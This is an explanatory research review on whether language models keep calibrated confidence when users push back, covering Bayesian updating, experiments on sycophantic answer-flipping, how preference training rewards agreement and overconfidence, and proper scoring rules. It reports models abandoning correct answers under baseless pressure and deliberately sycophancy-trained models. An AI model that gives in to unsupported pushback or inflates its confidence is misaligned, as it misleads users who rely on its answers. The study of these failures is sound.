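# Can proper scoring rules train language models to keep calibrated confidence when users disagree?

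## What is a calibrated position, and when should a user's disagreement change it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability that their answer is correct when asked. Suppose a user asks for the longest river in Europe, and the model replies that it is the Volga and that it is 80% sure. The user writes back, "No, that's wrong," without giving a reason or naming another river. The model could repeat the 80%, lower it to 60%, or apologise and suggest the Danube. The Volga is correct, but the model has no answer key to check.

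*Pushback* is a message, like the user's, that disputes the model's answer, with or without giving a reason or an alternative. How the model should respond depends on what the 80% meant.

### Confidence and calibration

The 80% is the model's *reported confidence* (also called "verbalized confidence"), the probability of being right that it states in its output, where the user sees it. A researcher can also measure confidence by reading off the probability that the network gives to the words of its answer, or by asking the same question a hundred times and counting how often the answer comes back. These measurements can differ from the reported figure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that reported confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. The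 wording of the prompt also changes the reported figure.

A model is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. In symbols, if C is the reported confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so nobody can tell from the Volga answer alone whether 80% was the right confidence.

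The usual summary measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Take a model that has answered 100 questions:

| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
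| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.20 |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09. Perfect calibration would give zero.

The model in the table got 67 of its 100 answers right, so it could have scored a perfect ECE of zero by giving every answer 67% confidence. That would have given the reader no hint about which answers to double-check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point. Because of this problem, researchers usually report ECE with a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or with the Brier score, which squares the error of each answer individually.

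### Sycophancy, and the training that can produce it

*Sycophancy* is shifting an answer or its confidence toward what the user seems to believe or want, by more than the user's message justifies as evidence. Many studies omit the last condition and count any shift toward the user as sycophancy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) object in *BASIL* that a user's opinion is itself evidence, so a rational agent may well change its answer or confidence on hearing it.

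Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, go further and treat sycophancy about facts as a fault in a useful process, in which the model revises its answers based on the conversation but gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. They inserted the same false claim into questions that four frontier models had answered correctly, and varied its stated source. Credible outside sources influenced the models more than the user did. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which counts against the view that it is simply seeking approval. However, the user influenced the models more than a neutral third party with equally little support, and that difference remains unexplained.

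Training is probably part of the explanation. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a response, a program or a second model gives it a numerical score (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward is based on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly, training favours agreement. For questions with known answers, developers often use a *correctness-only reward* instead, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states.

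*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, draws several responses to the same prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's average. Responses above the average become more probable and those below it less so. If three of eight attempts at a question are right, the average reward is 0.375, so each right attempt gets +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375 (the standard version then divides by the spread of the group's rewards). If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from them. When the reward depends only on correctness, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages confident guessing. A reward that also depended on the stated confidence could distinguish lucky guesses from well-founded answers.

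### How far an objection should move the model

Anyone who wants to reward good responses to pushback has to know what a good response is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives an answer in terms of three numbers. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right before the user objects. Let a be the probability that the user objects when the answer is right, and b the probability that the user objects when it is wrong. After an objection, the model's confidence should be

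pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 are right, users who object to 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones will dispute 160 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Of those 280 disputed answers, 57% are right. So in the river example, if this user is like those users, the model should lower its confidence from 80% to about 57% and still answer the Volga. Dropping to 30% would be sycophantic, while staying at 80% would give the disagreement too little weight.

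In the same count, users left 720 answers unchallenged, of which 640 (89%) were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) observes that if disagreement should lower confidence, agreement from the same people should generally raise it. Measuring calibration only across whole conversations can miss a model's failure to make these adjustments. A model that reports 80% confidence regardless of users' reactions is right on 80% of all 1,000 answers, so its ECE is zero, but it is overconfident by 23 points on the answers users disputed. Evaluators therefore need to check calibration on disputed answers separately.

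The rule is simpler when written in odds. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and an objection multiplies the odds by a/b. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the multiplier is one third, which gives 4 to 3, or 57% again. If a equals b, the multiplier is 1 and the confidence should not change. This happens when a user objects to everything, or at random, so the objection provides no information about the answer. The size of the change also depends on the starting confidence. A multiplier of one third lowers a 99% chance only to 97%, but a 55% chance to 29%.

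Where would a and b come from? Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, splits the philosophical problem of disagreement into two questions: how good an advisor's judgment is, and what to do with the advisor's opinion given an assessment of it. Elga declines to answer the first, calling it huge and specific to each domain, and that seems right for users as well. Some rough estimates do exist. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged a position the user held, and had a language model judge whether the assistant was correct. A second model relabelled a subset. At the more reliable end, *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some planted errors. Putting these objection rates into the formula gives very different results for the same 80% answer:

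| Who objects | a (answer right) | b (answer wrong) | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Chatbot users, first judge (Huang) | 19% | 24% | 76% |
| Chatbot users, second judge (Huang) | 14% | 27% | 67% |
| Users in the worked example | 20% | 60% | 57% |
| Experts checking ratings (*EduPanel*) | 10% | 44% | 48% |

The two rows for chatbot users deserve some caution because the two judges agreed only moderately about which positions were correct, the comparison was exploratory, and these users were defending a view of their own, which someone asking about rivers usually isn't. But if the figures are even roughly right, an ordinary user's bare objection should lower confidence in an 80% answer by 4 to 13 points and rarely change the answer. Even after the expert's objection lowers the Volga to 48%, it is still the most likely answer, because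 all the other rivers share the remaining 52%.

When the user names an alternative, the model has a second candidate to weigh. In the encyclopedia's example, two students, Janice and Danny, have compared many mathematics problems on which their answers differed. Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and neither was right the other 20%. When they next disagree, and nothing else favours either of them, Danny should have 40% confidence in each of their answers.

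Elga's own view, the *equal weight view*, is that when you learn of a disagreement, you should assign the same probability to being right that you would have assigned beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind. The formula gives the same result in the simplest case, where the model is 80% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question and the user is an equally good judge, right 80% of the time, whose mistakes are independent of the model's. Such a user disputes 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so the disagreement should lower the model's confidence to 50%.

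That can look spineless, but Elga argues against giving yourself extra weight, say 70% in your own favour. After a long series of disagreements, you would become nearly certain that you were the better judge without having checked a single answer. A model reasons in the same circle if it dismisses each objection because its own answer still looks right, and concludes that users are unreliable. The rival *right-reasons view* permits whichever party has read the evidence correctly to stand firm. That may be right, but a model facing an objection has no independent way to find out whether it is that party.

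The equal weight view sometimes allows you to stay confident when someone disagrees with you. Suppose you and a friend each work out your equal share of a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. You may stay confident, since you would have said in advance that an answer that seems absurd to you is probably wrong. Likewise, a user who insists that the Amazon is the longest river in Europe gives the model very little reason to doubt that it is the Volga.

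The formula can also be used to test whether a model's confidence is consistent, though not whether it is calibrated. Atwell and colleagues ask a model for its own p, a and b, compute the confidence that follows, and compare it with the confidence the model states after seeing the evidence. The test needs no answer key, so it also works on moral or cultural questions. But a model would pass if it put the chance of users objecting to a right answer at zero and then dropped its confidence to zero at the first objection. Its confidence is calibrated only if a and b match how often users really object.

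Experiments on sycophancy often send a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, so a and b are both 1 and the message gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct. (The model can't know that, and might reasonably treat the sender as an ordinary user and lower its confidence by a few points.) The challenge can still help by making the model think again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, read small models' first answers directly from the network's probabilities, with no reasoning, and then sent "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model's accuracy rose by 5.7 points when its reply could run to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), but did not rise when the limit was 96. The new evidence came from the model's own reasoning. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. Room to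 reason may explain the difference, but that is a guess.

### Four outcomes of pushback

If an evaluator looks only at answers, and leaves confidence aside, pushback can end in four ways:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | Right answer kept | Right answer dropped |
| First answer wrong | Wrong answer kept | Wrong answer corrected |

(A model can also trade one wrong answer for another. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, use eight categories, which among other things separate adopting the user's error from drifting to some third answer.)

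A flip count adds up the right-hand column, so it combines the worst outcome (right to wrong) with the best (wrong to right). According to Celebi and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, SycEval, reported sycophancy of about 58%, and most of the shifts behind that figure went from wrong to right. In Lee's results, the two kinds of flip nearly cancelled out for one model. When challenged on science questions, it dropped 12.8% of its right answers and corrected 36.8% of its wrong ones. It had started with 76.6% right, so it lost roughly 10 answers and gained 9 per hundred questions. Lee derives a break-even rule from this arithmetic, which is that pushback raises accuracy only if first-answer accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers dropped. The threshold here is 74.2%, so the model became slightly less accurate, though the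 change was too small to rule out chance. The same two rates would have raised the accuracy of a model that started at 60%.

A low flip count is no safer to interpret. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of these cases, so some of Opus's apparent firmness was a failure to learn from good information.

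One remedy is to vary the message. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model drops a right answer under pressure without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong one when given a reference note. In its example of the second case, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, reads a note about Max Bruch's concerto, and changes its answer to Bruch. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applies the same contrast when scoring longer conversations. If a user suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, "I need you to take my side" should not change the model's view that intent is unproven. The model should change that view if it sees a verified message in which the colleague admits to doing it on purpose, and it fails if it does not.

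Judging a model by even the full table of four outcomes relies on hindsight. A model may drop a right answer because strong evidence pointed the other way, or correct a wrong one by giving in to a baseless assertion that turned out to be true. Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, as the Bayes standard also requires.

By that standard, models should also give up doubtful answers more easily, and they mostly do. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked models the same questions 50 or 100 times to measure how consistent each answer was, then suggested a wrong alternative. On economics questions, Qwen 2.5 32B switched 20% of the time when its answer had never varied and 61% when it had. They label switching from a fully consistent answer "pure sycophancy", which is a little too strong, since a model can give the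 same wrong answer 100 times in a row. But they are right that a raw switch rate partly measures how unsure the model already was. Switch rates also can't capture the drop in confidence from 80% to 57% in the Volga example, because the answer stays the same.

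## What happens to answers and confidence when users push back?

To tell whether a model lowers its confidence from 80% to 57% or to 30%, a researcher needs to measure that confidence before and after the objection. Asking for the first figure can bias the second, because the "80%" is still in the conversation when the model answers again. Experiments on people have the same problem and can't avoid it, since people can't forget a judgment on request. But a language model's only record of the conversation is the text it is given, so an experimenter can edit out the first figure before asking for the second.

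### A visible first answer and an opposing adviser

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, responds to advice. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answer letters, rescaled to match how often it was right. Then they repeated each question with advice from a fictional second model, which they described as 50% to 100% accurate. Because they wrote the advice themselves, they could make it agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it or give no opinion. They showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

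When the adviser said nothing, Gemma had no new information, so its confidence should not have changed. It stayed almost exactly the same when "xx" replaced the first answer. When the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high on average. Gemma wasn't merely copying the visible answer. In a side experiment on odd and even numbers, when the experimenters presented a wrong answer as the model's own, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for answers it had actually given.

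Opposing advice pushed the other way. When Gemma could not see its first answer and the adviser disagreed, it switched 85% of the time. The formula from the previous section gives the point at which it should have switched. On a two-option question, an adviser who is right with probability q disputes a right answer with probability 1 − q and a wrong one with probability q, so the model should change its answer only if its confidence was below q. Gemma switched far more readily:

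| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Bayes: switch if confidence is below | Gemma: switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking, because an adviser with 50% accuracy on these questions does no better than guessing and should get no weight.

Averaged over trials, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. For example, if a model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. If it moved 2.58 times as far, it would fall to 37%, and the model would change its answer.

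In an ordinary chat the first answer stays visible, so both biases operate at once. In that condition Gemma switched 39% of the time, and its final confidence in its first answer averaged 9 points above the Bayesian figure. Kumaran and colleagues still conclude that it gave opposing advice twice the proper weight, because they subtract the boost from seeing the answer before they compute the ratio. That assumes the boost is equally large with and without opposition, which may not be true. It is safer to say that two large errors roughly cancelled on average in this task. They may not cancel on a particular question, or when the objection is blunter or the user persists. GPT-4o showed both errors, and OpenAI's o1-preview showed the first (testing for the second requires probabilities that OpenAI did not expose). Real users also don't come with a stated accuracy rate, which makes the model's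 task harder than it was here.

### The objection and the answer that comes with it

A user who says "No, it's the Danube" is both objecting and offering another answer. *Not One Belief* separates the two. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. The experiment then continued each conversation with different user replies, keeping everything before the reply identical.

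| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is right | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 12 | 71 |
| States a wrong answer, no objection | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| States the right answer, no objection | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |

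(Most of the right answers that the model apparently lost on being told the right answer are errors of the automatic scoring.)

The model corrected far more mistakes when the user told it the right answer. Whether the user also said "you're wrong" made little difference, and the pattern held for other small and medium-sized models and other question sets. In every combination of model and question set that the author retained, an objection that included the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Politeness made no difference either. The model initially got about 40% of the questions wrong. It corrected its answer on about 30% of all the questions when the user said "I think it's" followed by the right answer, and on about 5% when the user said "I think you might be off."

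The paper concludes that the answer string affects the model and the stance does not. That is true of corrections, but the third row shows that an objection with no alternative answer also had a large effect. The model lost 60% of its right answers and fixed 15% of its wrong ones, so accuracy halved from about 60% to 30%. By the break-even rule in the previous section, a challenge like that would help only a model that was right less than 20% of the time. Oddly, a bare objection did more harm than an objection with a wrong answer attached (71 losses against 30). The difference in wording may fully explain this gap, which is a reason not to conclude much from any single phrasing.

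Models also depend on being told the answer when the help comes from a document. Four models that were still wrong after being asked again were given one sentence retrieved from reference texts. They corrected 90 of 111 errors when the best-ranked sentence contained the answer, but only 20 of 330 when it did not. Asking in a fresh chat corrected almost none, which is unsurprising because the models always chose the most probable next word and would tend to repeat themselves. When Qwen was allowed to abstain, it did so on 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the answers that were right. It was far too cautious, though its abstentions did partly separate errors from correct answers.

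### Four confidence figures for one conversation

The author used the same transcripts to compare four measures of confidence. The first two, which also appear in the previous section, are the model's reported confidence and the probability it gives to the words of its answer, here averaged over the words. The third is a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. The author trained it to tell right first answers from wrong ones and then left it unchanged. The fourth, P(True), is the probability that the model says yes when asked whether its answer is true. All four range from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change in each from the first answer to the second.

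| User's second message | Reported confidence | Probability of the words | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is right | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects, states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects, states the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Reported confidence fell by 10 points even when the user agreed, although agreement normally justifies more confidence. It fell by similar amounts whether the user supplied the right answer or a wrong one, even though accuracy rose to 85% with the right answer. In this model, reported confidence seems to have tracked the number of turns in the conversation and to have depended little on what the user said.

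The probe's score rose when the model adopted the right answer, but also when the model merely repeated a wrong one. The probe started as a fairly good detector of correct answers but ended up detecting answers the model was sticking to. P(True) held up best, ranking right answers above wrong ones about equally well before and after the user objected with a wrong answer, while the probability of the answer's words became much less informative.

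Calibration error depends just as heavily on how confidence is measured. After the wrong suggestions, ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for reported confidence, rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for the probability of the words, and barely changed for P(True). Despite its lower ECE, reported confidence was still about as far off on average. It averaged 28% before the suggestions, when 59% of answers were right, and 10% after them, when 44% were right. Zhang and colleagues report that persuasion raises calibration error, but interpreting that result requires knowing which kind of confidence they measured.

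These exact patterns are specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, reported more confidence after all four kinds of message. The study was also largely exploratory, and reported confidence fell under persuasion although the author had predicted it would rise. The measures disagreed in the other models too. Rewarding reported confidence may therefore improve the reported figures without changing the other three measures.

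### Which kinds of pressure work

Larger models that reason at length before answering are generally harder to talk out of their answers, with exceptions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine of them on 700 multiple-choice questions. After each correct answer, the model faced eight challenges in random order, from "Are you sure?" to insults and claims of expertise. GPT-5.1 gave up 33 of its 578 right answers at some point (6%), and GPT-OSS-120B 30 of 621 (5%). DeepSeek-R1 gave up 260 of 643 (40%), and Claude 4.5, which had the highest first-answer accuracy, 347 of 664 (52%). In most of these cases, the model returned to the right answer a few messages later. Because the study challenged only right answers, a model that ignored users would have scored perfectly, so a low rate could reflect either good judgment or a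 failure to consider what users say.

For every model, suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge, which fits the trivia experiment. The paper also attributes half of all failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity", but self-doubt combines two of the eight messages and social conformity three, while the wrong-suggestion category contains only one. Per message, a bare expression of doubt was about as effective as a wrong suggestion, with about 169 failures compared with 155. Emotional pressure accounts for about 139 failures per message and social conformity for 112.

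To compare kinds of pressure fairly, one should keep the wrong answer the same and vary how the user presents it. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, did so with five reasoning models and questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure. The user's wrong answer came either in the same message as the question or as a reply to the model's first answer. Averaged over the five models, the share of right answers that gave way to the user's was:

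| How the user presents the wrong answer | With the question | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| As a plain statement | 58% | 52% |
| With a claim of authority | 45% | 35% |
| As what other people think | 40% | 41% |
| As the user's belief | 30% | 33% |
| With strong conviction | 24% | 24% |

A flat statement sways models more than an appeal to expertise, and saying how sure one is sways them least. The top of this ranking stayed the same after rewording, but the order among the weaker kinds changed. The ranking looks backwards as a response to evidence, because a claim of authority should usually count for at least as much as no credentials. Models may treat "the answer is X" as a fact given in the question and "I'm certain it's X" as somebody's opinion, but nobody has tested this directly.

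Other studies have found different effects of authority. Li and colleagues found that an objection from a user claiming to be an expert was the weakest challenge for most models. Guo and colleagues found that models yielded more to "a panel of senior economists" than to a user's own opinion, and least to a neutral request to consider another option. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because the user claiming expertise named no alternative answer, while the economists were third parties who did.

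A visible first answer does not reliably protect models from pressure, although the Gemma experiment might suggest that it does. When the pressure came after the model's own answer, Grok 4.2's average rate of giving in fell from 37% to 11%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40% to 51%. When models did give in, the problem was largely in their reasoning. Islam and colleagues gave models back the reasoning they had produced without pressure, and on mathematical questions this restored 79% of the lost answers.

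Most of these experiments count answers and don't measure tone, which users see first. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 32,340 replies to disagreement from 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The simulated users objected ("That's completely false", "That's baseless") without offering an answer of their own. The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies, yet kept the original claim in 65%. They softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15%, and replaced it with a different claim in only 1.5%. Even among replies with an explicit apology, 59% kept the claim. An apology is therefore a poor sign that a model has dropped or changed its claim, and a study that counted apologies as sycophancy would mislabel many replies that kept the original claim.

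Models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 dropping its claim in 0.8% of replies and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 40%. Replies also varied by topic. When the user had asked for health advice, 57% of replies referred them to a doctor or another outside authority. A language model classified the replies, and it agreed only moderately with a human annotator on what had happened to the claim, though two humans agreed no better with each other. The original claims were not checked for correctness, so we can't tell from the 65% alone whether the models responded well.

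### Does uncertainty predict which answers give way?

On average, the seven models that Guo and colleagues tested were more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion when their answer had varied over repeated trials, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the subject. On economics questions, they adopted the suggestion 10% of the time when their answer had never varied and 38% when it had. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 29% and 40%. The gap also varied by model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the economics figures were 7% and 77%. For GPT-5.4, they were 6% and 22% on economics but 17% and 18% on diagnosis.

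Models gave in more when the experimenters suggested the wrong option the model had picked most often in the repeated trials than when they suggested one it had rarely or never picked, which is also how a Bayesian would behave. The 29% is harder to defend, because in those cases the model had given the same diagnosis every time and then changed it when the experimenters merely mentioned another.

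Li and colleagues are more pessimistic, finding that confidence in reasoning models barely tracks correctness. The correlation between the two was 0.07, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and confidence separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. They attribute this to long reasoning, which they say raises the model's confidence whether or not its answer is right.

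The bunching of scores around 93% is weak evidence that the model was overconfident, because of how the study measures confidence. It averages the log-probabilities of five tokens, the four in "The correct answer:" and the letter that follows. The model writes the first four with near certainty, which raises the average. If each of those four has a probability of 1, a letter with a probability of 71% gets a score of 93%, almost exactly the average confidence in the study. A letter at 25%, which is chance among four options, gets 76%, and the lowest confidence recorded was 75%.

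The correlation is probably also low because there were hardly any errors to predict. The group sizes match the number of GPT-5.1's initially correct answers, which suggests that the analysis included only those questions, and about 99% of its later answers to them were also correct. Even so, the least confident third of answers flipped in 9.3% of cases, compared with 6.2% for the most confident third. This difference is in the same direction as in the other studies, but much smaller.

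The paper also tested writing the model's earlier confidence into the conversation, which had worked for older models but did not help GPT-5.1. Inserting random numbers between 50% and 100% gave slightly higher average accuracy (98.9%) than inserting the real ones (98.3% or 98.4%), although accuracy was already 98.5% without any intervention, so there was little room to improve.

### Why ordinary training produces this

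Developers train most chatbots partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which response they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The classic evidence that these comparisons favour agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from one of Anthropic's preference datasets for 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage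 points. In a second test, they wrote responses to common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher in 45% of cases, and the average human rater preferred the endorsement in more than 35%.

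When users said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. But the link between reward and sycophancy was weaker than people often claim. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Its tendency to give the answer the user favoured, which is the kind of sycophancy closest to giving in to pushback, did not change much.

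A later theoretical account explains how the results could be so mixed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of the training, in which the model maximises reward but pays a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained model would agree with probability p. Write r for the reward of a response and β for how hard the training pushes. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the responses that agree with the user, and m₀ the same average over those that correct the user. After training, the probability of agreeing is

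pm₁ / (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀).

This is the update formula from the previous section with m₁ and m₀ in place of b and a. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, just as an objection should multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by b/a. But this multiplier depends on how the reward model scores agreement, not on how reliable the user is. If the ratio is 3, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 43% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 3% of the time. The same bias therefore increases agreement more when the model was already wavering, which may partly explain why models abandon uncertain answers more easily.

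When β is small, training increases sycophancy if agreeing earns more reward on average than correcting, and reduces it if correcting earns more. When β is large, a few agreeable responses with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase it. The paper compares the average rewards by using publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model's first answer. As a simple substitute for training, the paper then picks the highest-scoring of several responses. Choosing from more responses produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. So preference training increases sycophancy on some prompts and reduces it on others, and the overall effect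 depends on the mix of prompts, which is consistent with what happened to Claude 2.

The account also suggests subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, just enough to stop agreement from rising. The paper includes a proof that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but no model has been trained this way in the paper. Someone would also need to know which beliefs are false, because penalizing every agreement would teach the model to resist users who are right.

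Preference training distorts confidence too. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to pairs of responses from a standard test of reward models. When one reward model was given the same good response with high confidence and with low, it scored the high-confidence version higher in 2,884 of 2,973 cases. For bad responses, it did so in 2,598 of 2,972. Without stated confidence, this model scored the better response higher 92% of the time, but when the better response stated low confidence and the worse one high confidence, it scored the worse one higher 59% of the time. A second reward model favored the high-confidence version only about 60% of the time. Chatbots that had gone through preference training also mostly reported confidence near the top of the scale, while their predecessors used a wider range.

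The two biases need not occur together, since a model could learn to agree with users and still give calibrated confidence in its answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training for agreement harms calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 3,000 trivia questions for which the user proposed a wrong answer. A response earned +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 for anything in between, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for words like "definitely". Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, taking confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

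ECE was 0.097 before sycophancy training and 0.103 after, a rise that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38), so the result does not show the collapse described in the paper's title. Ordinary training on correct answers gave an ECE of 0.099. Sahoo calls the result a "directional" deterioration and reports that some damage remained after a standard statistical correction, but after that correction the sycophantic model had a lower ECE than the original (0.042 against 0.060).

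Sycophancy training could still harm calibration despite the null result, because the training here may not have made the model sycophantic. In a check before training, Qwen corrected the user in two of three sample conversations. GRPO compared four responses at a time, so whenever all four contradicted the user, the penalty for disagreement cancelled out and the model could learn only from the bonus for confident words. Sahoo reports no test of whether the trained model agreed with users more than before. The calibration questions also contained no user opinion or objection, so even a very sycophantic model could have shown no loss of calibration. A better experiment would first confirm that the model had learned to give in, then measure its confidence on the answers that users dispute.

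## Why does a proper scoring rule make honest confidence the best report?

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters might find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and so report something other than what they expected. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts that removed the incentive to do this. A developer who wants to reward a language model's reported confidence needs a score with the same property.

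A *scoring rule* turns a reported probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters would expect no other report to score better on average than the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if they would expect every other report to score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to at least 1952.

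The correctness-only reward is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores stated confidence and so gives a model the same reward whether or not that confidence is honest. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives another example, a rule that counts how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of 50%. Forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score under this rule.

### The Brier score

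Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. If the answer is right, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)², and if it is wrong, the penalty is q². The average penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the report. The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

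With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a report of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Compared with reporting 70%, claiming certainty lowers the penalty from 0.09 to zero when the answer is right, but raises it from 0.49 to 1 when the answer is wrong. Wrong answers are frequent enough that the average penalty rises.

The extra penalty is the square of the gap, so small errors add little. A report that is 5 percentage points off adds 0.0025 to the average penalty, while one that is 30 points off adds 0.09, or 36 times as much. The Brier score therefore discourages gross overconfidence much more strongly than it encourages correcting an error of a few points.

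### Linear and logarithmic scores

Squaring may look like an unnecessary complication. A simpler scheme would pay the model the probability it gave to what actually happened, which is q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. The average payment would be

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

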